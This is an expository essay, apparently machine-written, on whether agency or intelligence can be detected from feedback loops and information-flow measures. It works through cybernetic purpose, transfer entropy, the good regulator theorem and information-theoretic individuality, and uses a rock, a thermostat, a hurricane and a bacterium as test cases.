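# Can Agency or Intelligence Be Identified from Causal Loops and Information Flow Alone?

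## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People and animals are the standard examples, and many researchers also include bacteria, robots or some computer programs. Researchers disagree about what such a system must be like physically. One family of answers, with roots in the cybernetics of the 1940s, relies only on a system's physical organisation. Some of these proposals identify agents by causal loops, in which a system's output affects its own later input or state. Others use the information passing between a system and its surroundings, or boundaries that show up in the statistics of its behaviour. Researchers have made similar proposals about intelligence.

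In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) posed the underlying puzzle in terms of volumes of space. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, they govern both a room with a person in it and an empty room, yet the two seem to differ in some important way. Biehl noted that volumes without people are usually much less dangerous. To avoid letting intuition decide the answer, Biehl worked with simple mathematical universes, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell updates its state from its own state and its neighbours' by a fixed rule. The rule contains no reference to agents or goals. The question is whether someone who knew the full dynamics of such a universe could tell which patterns in it are agents, or which are intelligent.

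Most familiar definitions of an agent are of little help in a universe without labels, where nobody has yet specified which variables are the sensors. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed several definitions from artificial intelligence and robotics, including a textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. They objected that such definitions rely on other undefined terms, such as sensing, action and goal.

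Loops and information flow might bear on agency in three ways. They might be necessary, so that every agent has them. They might be sufficient, so that everything that has them is an agent. Or they might only be evidence, so that finding them makes it more likely that a system is an agent. One agent without loops would refute the claim that loops are necessary, and one non-agent with loops would refute the claim that they are sufficient. The evidential claim survives both discoveries. It needs only that loops be more common among agents than among other things:

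P(loop | agent) > P(loop | not an agent)

Even this modest claim has a catch, since checking it requires some independent way of knowing which systems are agents.

Papers on this question differ in how much they claim. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) makes a narrower claim. It proves that information is necessary for success at one precisely specified regulation task, and denies that information is enough for agency or life. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) comes closer to a definition. It suggests that a system is an autonomous agent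 to the extent that it has a lot of "semantic information", meaning information about its environment that it needs to continue existing.

### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

Agency is about acting towards a goal, intelligence about how well or how flexibly a system does so, and consciousness about whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A system may have some of these without the others. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and reserve "intelligence" for systems that also learn, monitor how well their learning is working and adapt when it fails. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people. Such a program is intelligent in a narrow domain, though few would call it conscious. *Can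 AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a hypothetical "experience machine" that has experiences but chooses and controls nothing. A real but less clear case is blindsight, in which some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing. Blindsight has served as an example of intelligent action without consciousness, but Kagan and colleagues doubt that the responses amount to agency.

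People use the word "agent" in very different senses. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, call an account weak if it counts every interacting system as an agent, and strong if it demands something very specific, such as a minimal degree of consciousness. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, mention uses that include thermostats and even traumatic memories, which can persist in a brain despite its owner's efforts to suppress them. Their own definition is much stricter, requiring an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. A physical test might succeed for one of these notions and fail for another, so a claim to have found "agency" in some dynamics means little unless its author says which notion they mean.

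### Causal loops, unrolled in time

In a heated room with a thermostat, the temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. A diagram of this is a circle, which can make it look as if the temperature were causing itself. Once each variable carries a time, the circle disappears. The temperature at noon affects the heater a moment later, and the heater affects the temperature after that:

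temperature at 12:00 → heater at 12:01 → temperature at 12:02 → heater at 12:03

No arrow points backwards in time. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) likewise says that the graph of any two series of events that influence each other has no cycles, because no influence is instantaneous. "Spiral" would be a better word than "loop". Some physicists use "causal loop" in a stricter sense. In *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021), one kind of loop exists when a variable X affects a distinct variable Y and Y also affects X. The temperature at 12:00 and the heater at 12:01 do not affect each other in both directions, and feedback never requires them to.

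Researchers in artificial life treat the exchange between an agent and its world the same way. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) describes the "perception-action loop" as a network of causal relations among four processes: the states over time of the environment, the sensor, the actuator and the agent's memory.

Unrolling a loop also shows how little a loop can require, since anything that lasts has an arrow from its present state to its future state. LuValle and colleagues included an extreme case among their controls, a cellular automaton in which every cell keeps its value. If an experimenter flips one cell, the change stays there for good and never reaches a neighbour. If that counts as a loop, everything durable has one. A useful definition therefore has to say what the influence must pass through on its way back, whether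 the environment or other parts of the system.

### What "information flow" can mean

The simplest measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The formula is symmetric in X and Y, so it cannot give a direction, and it does not show causation. Suppose that Z is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and that a machine copies Z to both X and Y. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2, where independent variables would give them 1/4. Each contributes ½ log₂ 2, and the total is one bit, the most that two binary variables can share. Yet X does nothing to Y. If someone reaches in and sets X to 1, Y is still 0 half the time.

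Reaching in is what the literature calls an intervention, written do(X = x). Janzing and colleagues give the standard recipe, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Then delete the factor for X, fix X at x, and leave every other factor alone. The recipe presupposes a graph without cycles, which is one reason why unrolling loops in time matters. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani used it in 2008 to define an interventional information flow. In the simplest case it is

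I(X→Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | do(X = x)) log₂ [ P(y | do(X = x)) / Σ P(x′) P(y | do(X = x′)) ]

with the inner sum running over all values x′ of X. This is the mutual information that X and Y would share if an experimenter set X at random, with the frequencies P(x), and watched Y. For the copied coin flip it is zero.

Intervening is often impractical, and many studies of brains and other complex systems rely on transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much the past of X helps to predict the present of Y, for someone who already knows the past of Y:

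T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y)

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, but it is still a measure of prediction. In a variant of the coin example, Z is a fresh flip at every step, and each flip is copied to X and then, one step later, to Y. X therefore predicts Y perfectly and Y's own past doesn't help predict it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, even though X has no effect on Y.

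The opposite error, missing an influence that exists, bears more directly on loops. Janzing and colleagues repeat an example from Ay and Polani in which two variables copy each other at every step, so that Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁ = Yₜ. The system consists entirely of a causal loop. But because Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ₋₁, Y's past already determines its future, and X's past adds no information. The same holds with X and Y swapped, so transfer entropy, the most popular predictive measure, is zero in both directions. If the starting values are fair bits, the interventional flow at each step is one bit.

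Interventions do not remove every ambiguity. Take a stairwell light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, where flipping either switch changes the light. In symbols, R = U1 XOR U2: the light R is on (1) when the two switches are in different positions and off (0) when they match. Let both positions be fair random bits. Someone who knows only U1 still has even odds on the light, and the same goes for U2. Someone who knows both is certain. So, as LuValle and colleagues point out,

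I(U1;R) = I(U2;R) = 0, but I((U1,U2);R) = 1 bit

Setting U1 by hand doesn't change this as long as U2 stays random, because the light is on half the time either way. If we hold U2 fixed, flipping U1 changes the light every time, and the flow from U1 becomes one bit. LuValle and colleagues regard these as different experiments, each with its own correct answer.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use such cases to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. In one of their examples, Y's next value is the XOR of its own last value and X's last value. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, although X's past alone does not help predict Y's next value. One could equally credit the bit to Y's past. They conclude that the bit comes from the two pasts jointly, and that any measure assigning it to one source is wrong. They conjecture that Ay and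 Polani's measure has the same weakness.

These differences also appear in systems larger than two or three bits. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour in the rule 54 cellular automaton. Transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they also took the receiving cell's other neighbour into account, while the interventional measure was 0.523 bits. Much of the gap comes from the automaton's background, where cells run through a repeating pattern. Transfer entropy is close to zero there because a cell's own past predicts its next state, but changing one cell would still change its neighbour. Transfer entropy is high at the gliders, which are compact patterns that travel across the background. Lizier and Prokopenko accept both results because they take the interventional measure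 to map the system's causal structure and transfer entropy to identify the computation occurring in it.

Even "causal" information flow has more than one definition. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies a measure based on how intervention changes a variable's entropy, or uncertainty, and shows that it differs from Ay and Polani's measure. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a more basic doubt about how far the result of an intervention describes the flow in the undisturbed system, since intervening disturbs the system.

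No single quantity is "the information flow" of a system, so a theory that appeals to it has to name a measure, say which variables stay fixed and which vary, and specify a period of time. These choices tend to go with a view of agency. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, sorts formal definitions by whether they rest on prediction, on causation or on a system's relations to other systems. Under the predictive approach, calling something an agent means that treating it as one helps to predict it. The causal approach tries to define agency by a property of the system itself, though Baltieri doubts that it avoids dependence on an observer.

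### Four test cases

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that would apply to a rock, a hurricane and a bacterium. These three and a thermostat make good test cases because each is difficult for a different kind of account.

A rock is clearly not an agent, but it has several properties that matter in theories of agency. It holds its form for longer than most organisms live. It warms in the sun and cools at night, so its temperature carries information about the weather, and its current state affects its later state. Rocks are therefore a problem for any account on which persistence, correlation or mere interaction is enough for agency.

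A thermostat has an obvious feedback loop and what looks like a goal, but the goal is a setting that somebody else chose. Artificial intelligence textbooks class it as a simple agent, whereas Kagan and colleagues expect most people to deny that it is a true one. The thermostat is hard to classify even in their own scheme, which ranks systems by whether they merely react, have a memory, or can also change how they respond. They put the classical on/off thermostat in the lowest class and the "bang-bang" thermostat in the class above, although "bang-bang" is the engineers' name for on/off control.

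A hurricane has no designer and no set point, but it keeps itself going. Heat flowing from a warm ocean to cold air powers it, and its winds draw up more of the heat and moisture that sustain them. This is a problem for accounts that tie agency to self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) responds to this kind of worry by also requiring a system to sense its environment and adjust its own activity in response. Whether a hurricane does this depends on how strictly one interprets "sense".

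The bacterium detects a chemical gradient and swims along it towards food, which keeps it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even simpler, cell-like systems can be genuine agents. The bacterium is a hard case for the demanding accounts, because it is far from clear that it has a model of the world or compares alternatives in the way that Adlam and colleagues require. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant that senses the direction of food just as well but swims the other way. The mutant may take in as much information as the normal bacterium, so it is hard to distinguish the two by counting bits alone.

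## Feedback control as the mark of purpose

The oldest modern proposal ties purpose to feedback control, a causal loop that shrinks the gap between a measured quantity and a reference value. It grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to a short paper that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

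*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defends the idea of purpose, which scientists distrusted because it seemed to require a future goal to cause present behaviour. The paper proposes classifying behaviour in steps, looking only at how an object's outputs relate to its inputs and ignoring what the object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no specific final condition.

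Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback while it is under way. A snake's strike is probably too fast for the snake to correct, whereas an amoeba keeps adjusting as it follows a source. Feedback behaviour can also involve prediction. The amoeba does not predict where the source will go, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

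Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error governs what the object does next. This definition needs no backward causation, because the error exists now even though the goal lies in the future. It still depends partly on interpretation, because the error is the distance to the final state "interpreted as the purpose".

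### A thermostat in numbers

Take a room at its set point of 20 °C, and suppose that a cold front would cool it by d = 10 degrees if the heating stayed as it was. Most household thermostats simply switch on and off, but a proportional one is easier to analyse. It adds heat in proportion to the error e, the number of degrees by which the room falls short. If each degree of error produces K degrees' worth of warming, then K is the gain, and once the room has settled

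e = d − Ke, so e = d/(1 + K)

With a gain of 9, the 10-degree drop becomes a drop of 1 degree. The heater supplies the other 9 degrees, which it can do only while the 1-degree error remains. Raising the gain to 19 halves the error, but no finite gain removes it. An integrating controller brings the error to zero against a constant disturbance, because its output keeps growing as long as any error remains.

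The formula gives the error only once the room has settled. To follow it on the way there, suppose that the heater moves 5% of the way each minute towards the output that the current error calls for, and that the room responds at once. The error then runs

10 → 5.5 → 3.25 → 2.13 → 1.56 → … → 1

If the heater instead jumped the whole way each minute, and could cool as well as heat, the room would go from 10 degrees too cold to 80 too hot and then to 730 too cold. The same loop, with the same gain, would drive the temperature further from its target instead of controlling it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that something similar happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

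### Goals that do not exist

In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the 1943 definition is far too broad, since almost any process ends in some definite relation to some other object. It also excludes clear cases of purpose, such as a person groping in the dark for matches that aren't there, or alchemists searching for a philosopher's stone that never existed. These people would have no purpose under the definition, because it treats a goal as a relation to an actual object and requires signals from the goal to guide the behaviour.

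Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year that a scientific notion of purpose must be recognisable from behaviour, without speculation about what goes on inside the system. This defends their method but does little to answer the example of the person looking for matches.

In 1959 another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, developed the problem. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole never reaches the relation to a mouse that supposedly defines its goal. Behaviour that does reach an end raises the converse difficulty, because it reaches many ends at once. A torpedo that hits a ship also reaches the ship's engine, the source of a noise and a particular patch of sea, and the final relation doesn't settle which of these it was seeking. Scheffler suggested that learning could explain some of these cases. A baby may cry for its mother because crying brought her in the past. This explanation needs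 only past events, so it holds whether or not she comes this time.

The control theorist's best reply is to place the goal inside the system. A thermostat compares the room's current temperature with a stored setting, so it needs no signal from a room at 20 °C, which may not exist yet. If the owner sets the dial to 30 °C in a house that can't get warmer than 25 °C, the heater runs constantly and fails to reach the setting, but the reference value is still 30 °C. The same reply covers a cat at an empty mousehole, provided that the cat has some internal standard that its current perceptions don't meet. However, this reply gives up the 1943 paper's aim of identifying purpose from the relation between outputs and inputs alone, because someone also has to find the internal reference.

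### Testing for control

The engineer William Powers built a psychology on this internal reference. In his perceptual control theory, which he developed from the 1950s, organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions near reference values. A driver in a gusty wind turns the wheel in a pattern nobody could have planned, to keep the view of the road ahead nearly steady. The output of one loop can set the reference for a lower one, so that wanting to get home sets the speed, and the speed sets the pressure on the pedal. In engineered systems, by contrast, the user usually sets the reference from outside.

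Powers also proposed the test for the controlled variable, a way to discover what a system is controlling. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes the procedure. An experimenter picks a variable, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and checks whether it changes much less than the physics would predict. If so, the experimenter looks for something else that changed in a way that opposed the disturbance. In the heated room, a cold front that should have lowered the temperature by 10 degrees lowers it by 1, and the heater's output has risen enough to make up the other 9. The ratio of the expected change to the observed one is 1 + K, where K is the gain, so the test also measures the gain. The disturbance must be mild enough for the system to counteract, or there will be no control to observe.

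This offers an answer to Scheffler's problem of too many goals. To find out whether a torpedo is seeking the ship or the noise, an experimenter can tow a noisy decoy away from the ship and see which one the torpedo follows. The test is limited by how well the experimenter can vary the candidate goals separately, since two variables that always change together will produce the same result.

Intervention matters in this test because passive observation can miss a loop completely. Kennaway simulated an integrating controller with a constant reference and a slowly varying random disturbance. The controller worked well, with the disturbance varying about 23 times as much as the error. The action and the controlled variable affect each other directly, yet their correlation was 0.002. The action and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the controller senses only the controlled variable.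 The correlation between the controlled variable and the disturbance was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero in this simulation. Inferring direct causal links from these correlations would wrongly connect the action to the disturbance and miss the loop between the action and the controlled variable.

Neither longer runs nor small changes to the parameters restore the correlation, because successful control holds one variable nearly constant while the action takes whatever value cancels the disturbance. Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume "faithfulness", roughly that causal connections show up as statistical dependence unless the structure of the causal graph rules it out. These methods treat exact cancellation as an unlikely accident, but cancelling disturbances is the function of a control system.

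The result has limits, however. In the proportional thermostat with a fixed set point, the heater's output is exactly K times the error, so precise measurements would show a perfect correlation. High gain makes this correlation hard to measure because the error is so small. At a gain of 99, disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 degrees move the room by only 0.1 degrees, and a thermometer with random errors of half a degree would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.2 in size. More general statistics may also detect relations that correlation misses. In the integrating controller, the error is proportional to the action's rate of change, and the correlation between a bounded quantity and its own rate of change averages out to zero. Kennaway points out that mutual information can detect this kind of relation between the voltage and current of a capacitor. But if the voltage varies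 at random and the time between measurements is long compared with its fluctuations, the mutual information disappears too.

Interventions can also mislead an experimenter who doesn't know about the controller. A candle placed next to a thermostat makes the furnace run less, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that the furnace detects candles.

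A system can be stable without being a control system. A nail holds a picture in place against various forces, and a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push. Kennaway excludes such things by requiring that a control system draw on a source of energy to keep its variable at the reference. This fits the 1943 classification, which began with the source of the energy, but *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early talk on cybernetics, describes energy as immaterial to the problem because information went around the circuit. The energy requirement is needed because someone who saw only the disturbances and the resulting positions could not tell a proportional controller from a spring. The controller leaves an error of d/(1 + K), and a ball on a spring is displaced by the force divided by the spring's stiffness, so both errors grow in proportion to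 the disturbance.

### How much information control needs

If a feedback loop carries information, we should be able to say how much information a given amount of control requires. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who saw living things as regulators that keep variables such as body temperature within survivable limits, gave an early answer in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator faces eight possible disturbances and has only two responses, and that under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. At least four different outcomes must remain. The regulator needs a greater variety of responses to reduce that number further.

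Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proved a more general bound. Let X be the state of a system before control, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, so a controller that confines the system to fewer states reduces it by ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller chooses its action without sensing X, while a closed-loop one uses a measurement. The bound is

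ΔH(closed) ≤ max ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any fixed action can achieve, from any starting distribution. Each bit removed beyond that requires at least one bit of information about the initial state.

In a simple example, a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8-degree range, and a controller can only shift it up or down by a chosen amount. A fixed shift moves the range without narrowing it, so the open-loop term is zero. A sensor that detects which of the eight 1-degree intervals the temperature is in supplies three bits. If the controller then shifts the middle of that interval to the target, the final temperature lies within a 1-degree range, and the controller has removed exactly three bits of uncertainty.

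A controller can also fail to use the information it receives. Suppose the temperature has a bell-shaped distribution and the sensor's random errors are as large as the variation in temperature. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects by the full reading doesn't reduce the temperature's entropy, because it replaces the original variation with an equal amount of sensor error. If it corrects by half the reading, it reduces the entropy by the full half bit.

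Touchette and Lloyd also found a counterpart to Kennaway's result. When every available action removes the same amount of entropy, a closed-loop controller reaches the limit only if its action and the final state share no information. In the simplest case, the controller either turns over a coin or leaves it alone. A controller that sees the coin can always make it end heads up. Its action depends on which side was up at the start, but because the coin always ends heads up, the final state gives no information about which action the controller took.

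The bound has two weaknesses as a test for agency. First, it concerns how narrowly a controller confines a system, regardless of which states it confines the system to. A faulty thermostat that reliably brings every room to 45 °C removes as much entropy as a good one. Second, if any one available action would force the system into a single state by itself, the open-loop term is so large that the bound requires no information. A ball settling in a bowl loses entropy this way without measuring anything. The bound therefore ties information to the extra order that sensing makes possible, but connecting that order with a goal requires another argument.

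### Does a good regulator need a model?

One famous result seems to require that a regulator have a model of its environment, which is more than information about it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in state S, a regulator that produces a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). The regulator is then a "model" in the sense that h maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

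To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcome probabilities more unequal, which lowers their entropy. But that entropy was already as low as possible, so all the responses used in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep exactly one response for each state and discard the rest without making regulation any worse.

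The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. Their notion of a model is also very weak. If one response works equally well in every state, a regulator that always gives it counts as a model, because its response is still a function of the system's state. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the result would be perfectly predictable if every plane at an airport crashed. The theorem therefore gives little support to their conclusion that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, at least in the usual sense of "model".

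In the same paper, Conant and Ashby call the thermostat's method, control by error, primitive and inferior, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. A cow ordinarily senses cold air at its skin and responds before its blood cools. The centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood does cool is only a reserve. Kennaway argues that a controller that sensed only the causes of disturbance would leave every unsensed cause unopposed, and would need an accurate model of how the sensed causes affect the variable it controls. An outdoor thermometer lets a heating system respond to a cold front, but not to an open window. The cow's use of both methods suggests that the two points are compatible.

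In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) rebuild the theorem around a different idea of a model, partly in response to the many artificial life systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines, and pick out a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the dynamics never leave. An observer can then treat the environment states that occur with a given agent state in that collection as the ones the agent "believes" possible when in that state.

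An on/off thermostat shows how this works. Suppose that the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and that the thermostat switches on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C. The system then cycles through four joint states:

(on, 20) → (on, 21) → (off, 22) → (off, 21) → (on, 20)

When the thermostat is on, an observer can interpret it as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 21 or 22 °C. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 20 or 21 °C, turned on the heat and then read 22 °C would conclude that it was at 22 °C, which is one of the two temperatures in the "off" belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator, as they define the term, can be interpreted this way.

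Virgo and colleagues also apply the result to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with the beliefs attributed to a detective, which change with every clue. Trivial models explain how a regulator can seem to have no model, but they also mean that being interpretable as having a model does not distinguish agents from doorstops. The degree to which the beliefs depend on the system's state might distinguish them, but Virgo and colleagues leave that to future work. In their theory, the observer also chooses the boundary and the goal, so the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

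### Feedback and optimisation

More recently Alex Flint, writing on an internet forum about AI alignment, has defended a view close to that of 1943. *Feedback is central to agency* defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, in a way that moves the whole system towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. The variety matters because a car on a known, empty route can follow a fixed list of turns, but one that shares the road with other vehicles has to respond to what it senses.

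The post also distinguishes levels of feedback. A thermostat has a single loop through the world. A self-driving car also has an inner loop, in which a search repeatedly improves a plan by simulating its results. The chosen plan then guides the car through the outer loop. A tree has no internal search, as far as anyone knows, but it regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water supply moves. *Feedback is central to agency* treats the tree's adaptive behaviour as more sophisticated than that of any machine. On this account, planning is one powerful way to achieve feedback control, but an agent can do without it.

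Flint has also proposed a broader notion, the optimising system, which is a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a small target set, even when disturbed on the way. The definition applies to the whole system and does not require identifying a part that does the optimising. Flint accepts that it includes things that are not goal-directed agents. Readers objected that it is too broad even as an account of optimisation, since it would include a metal bar with one hot end, which moves reliably towards a uniform temperature. They also pointed out that the apparent size of the starting range depends on which variables an observer uses to describe the system. Convergence is therefore a weaker condition than feedback control, and a defender of the cybernetic view has reason to insist on feedback control.

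### The control view applied to the four cases

The rock is not purposeful, because it supplies no energy to oppose disturbances. If the air around it cools by 10 degrees, the rock eventually cools by 10 degrees too. It passes only the looser test of convergence, for instance by settling at the bottom of a slope.

The thermostat is the view's model case. It has a reference value, acts on the difference between that value and the room's temperature, and passes Powers's test. The loop works the same way even though somebody else chose the setting. On this view, then, a thermostat has a purpose. Those who think it is too simple to have one will count this against the view, but Rosenblueth and colleagues intended the result. They held that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and living things.

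The hurricane is harder to judge. Its winds draw up more heat and moisture, which strengthen the winds further, and this positive feedback amplifies changes instead of correcting them. But friction at the sea surface rises faster with wind speed than the heat supply does, so a mature storm can settle at a roughly steady strength and return to it after a small disturbance. Requiring an energy source does not exclude the hurricane, because it has one. However, it seems to lack a reference, such as a setting that one could change while leaving the rest of the mechanism alone. A strict reading of control therefore excludes the hurricane, along with the ball in the bowl, while a looser reading that accepts any steady state as a reference includes it.

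The bacterium qualifies more easily. A species such as *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising. What it senses affects how it moves, which changes what it senses next. In the 1943 scheme this is feedback without prediction, as in the amoeba. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert's mutant, which swims away from food, qualifies too. Its loop steers it just as reliably, though it leads the mutant towards starvation. By the standards of control theory the mutant succeeds, and nothing in its loop makes swimming away from food the wrong goal.

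## Finding an agent's boundary from statistics

To say that a thermostat controls a room, or that a bacterium steers towards food, we first have to separate the thermostat from the room and the bacterium from the water. Control theorists take this division as given. Other researchers try to find it in the data by treating an agent as a region whose behaviour is statistically set apart from its surroundings. With enough measurements, they could then discover agents without knowing in advance what they look like.

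### Individuals as patterns that predict themselves

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. The definition is meant to work even for visitors to another planet who want to identify the individuals there while assuming as little as possible about life. Cell membranes would be a poor guide, because they may be only one way that particular systems hold together. An ant colony has no membrane and most of its workers never reproduce, yet it persists and adapts. Under this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as bodies contain cells. The definition doesn't mention goals or actions, so it is at most a first step towards identifying agents.

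Let S be the current state of a candidate system, E the current state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. The information that S and E together give about S′ can be divided up in two ways:

I(S′; S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". One division credits the system with everything that its own state predicts and leaves the remainder to the environment, while the other credits the environment first. Krakauer and colleagues take three of these terms as measures:

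- A* = I(S′;S), organismal individuality
- A = I(S′;S|E), colonial individuality
- nC = I(S′;E|S), environmental determination

The last is a one-step transfer entropy, so it measures prediction and not causal influence. Systems with a single bit of state show how the three differ:

| How the system gets its next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a fresh coin flip in the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
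| Takes the XOR of its state and a fresh coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates in step with an alternating environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A* counts all the predictive information in the system, including any that the environment also has. Krakauer and colleagues associate it with complex organisms, which share a lot of information with their environment through adaptation. The measure A leaves out this shared information and adds predictive information available only from the system and environment together. They associate it with microbes, which they say share little information with their environment and regulate themselves through constant interaction with it. Their example of environmental determination is vortices that form in a fluid because of a temperature gradient. In messier systems, information theorists still disagree about how to measure the shared and joint information.

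To find a boundary, an analyst moves variables from the environment into the system and checks how the scores change. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes enlarging the system until further additions no longer help to predict its future. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its muscles should improve the prediction, but adding a second animal's limbs should not.

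The problem with A* and A is that they never fall as the system grows. Two unrelated memory bits on opposite sides of the Earth score two bits together and one bit each. Environmental determination doesn't solve this, because the universe as a whole has no environment and so scores zero, the best possible score. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot locate exact borders unless the analyst also penalizes size. Integrated information, a rival way of finding borders, compares a whole with its parts.

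One way to penalise larger groups is to divide the score by the number of parts. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, using a simulated ecosystem with 1,024 possible species, where each species' success depends on which others are present. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate and measured how well a group's past population predicted its future population. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did, and groups of five or six scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations formed. The measure therefore detects a real change in how the ecosystem is organised. Rajpal and colleagues describe the high-scoring groups as having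 greater "information-theoretic agency", but they measured how predictably the groups persist.

### Informational closure and autonomy

If nC is zero, a system is informationally closed. Someone who knows its current state learns nothing more about its next state by looking at the environment. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced this measure in 2006. A system that never interacts with anything is closed too, so they were interested in non-trivial closure, where the system also has information about its environment. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, write it as

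NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S)

which equals A* − A. The alternating system in the table scores one bit and the XOR system scores minus one.

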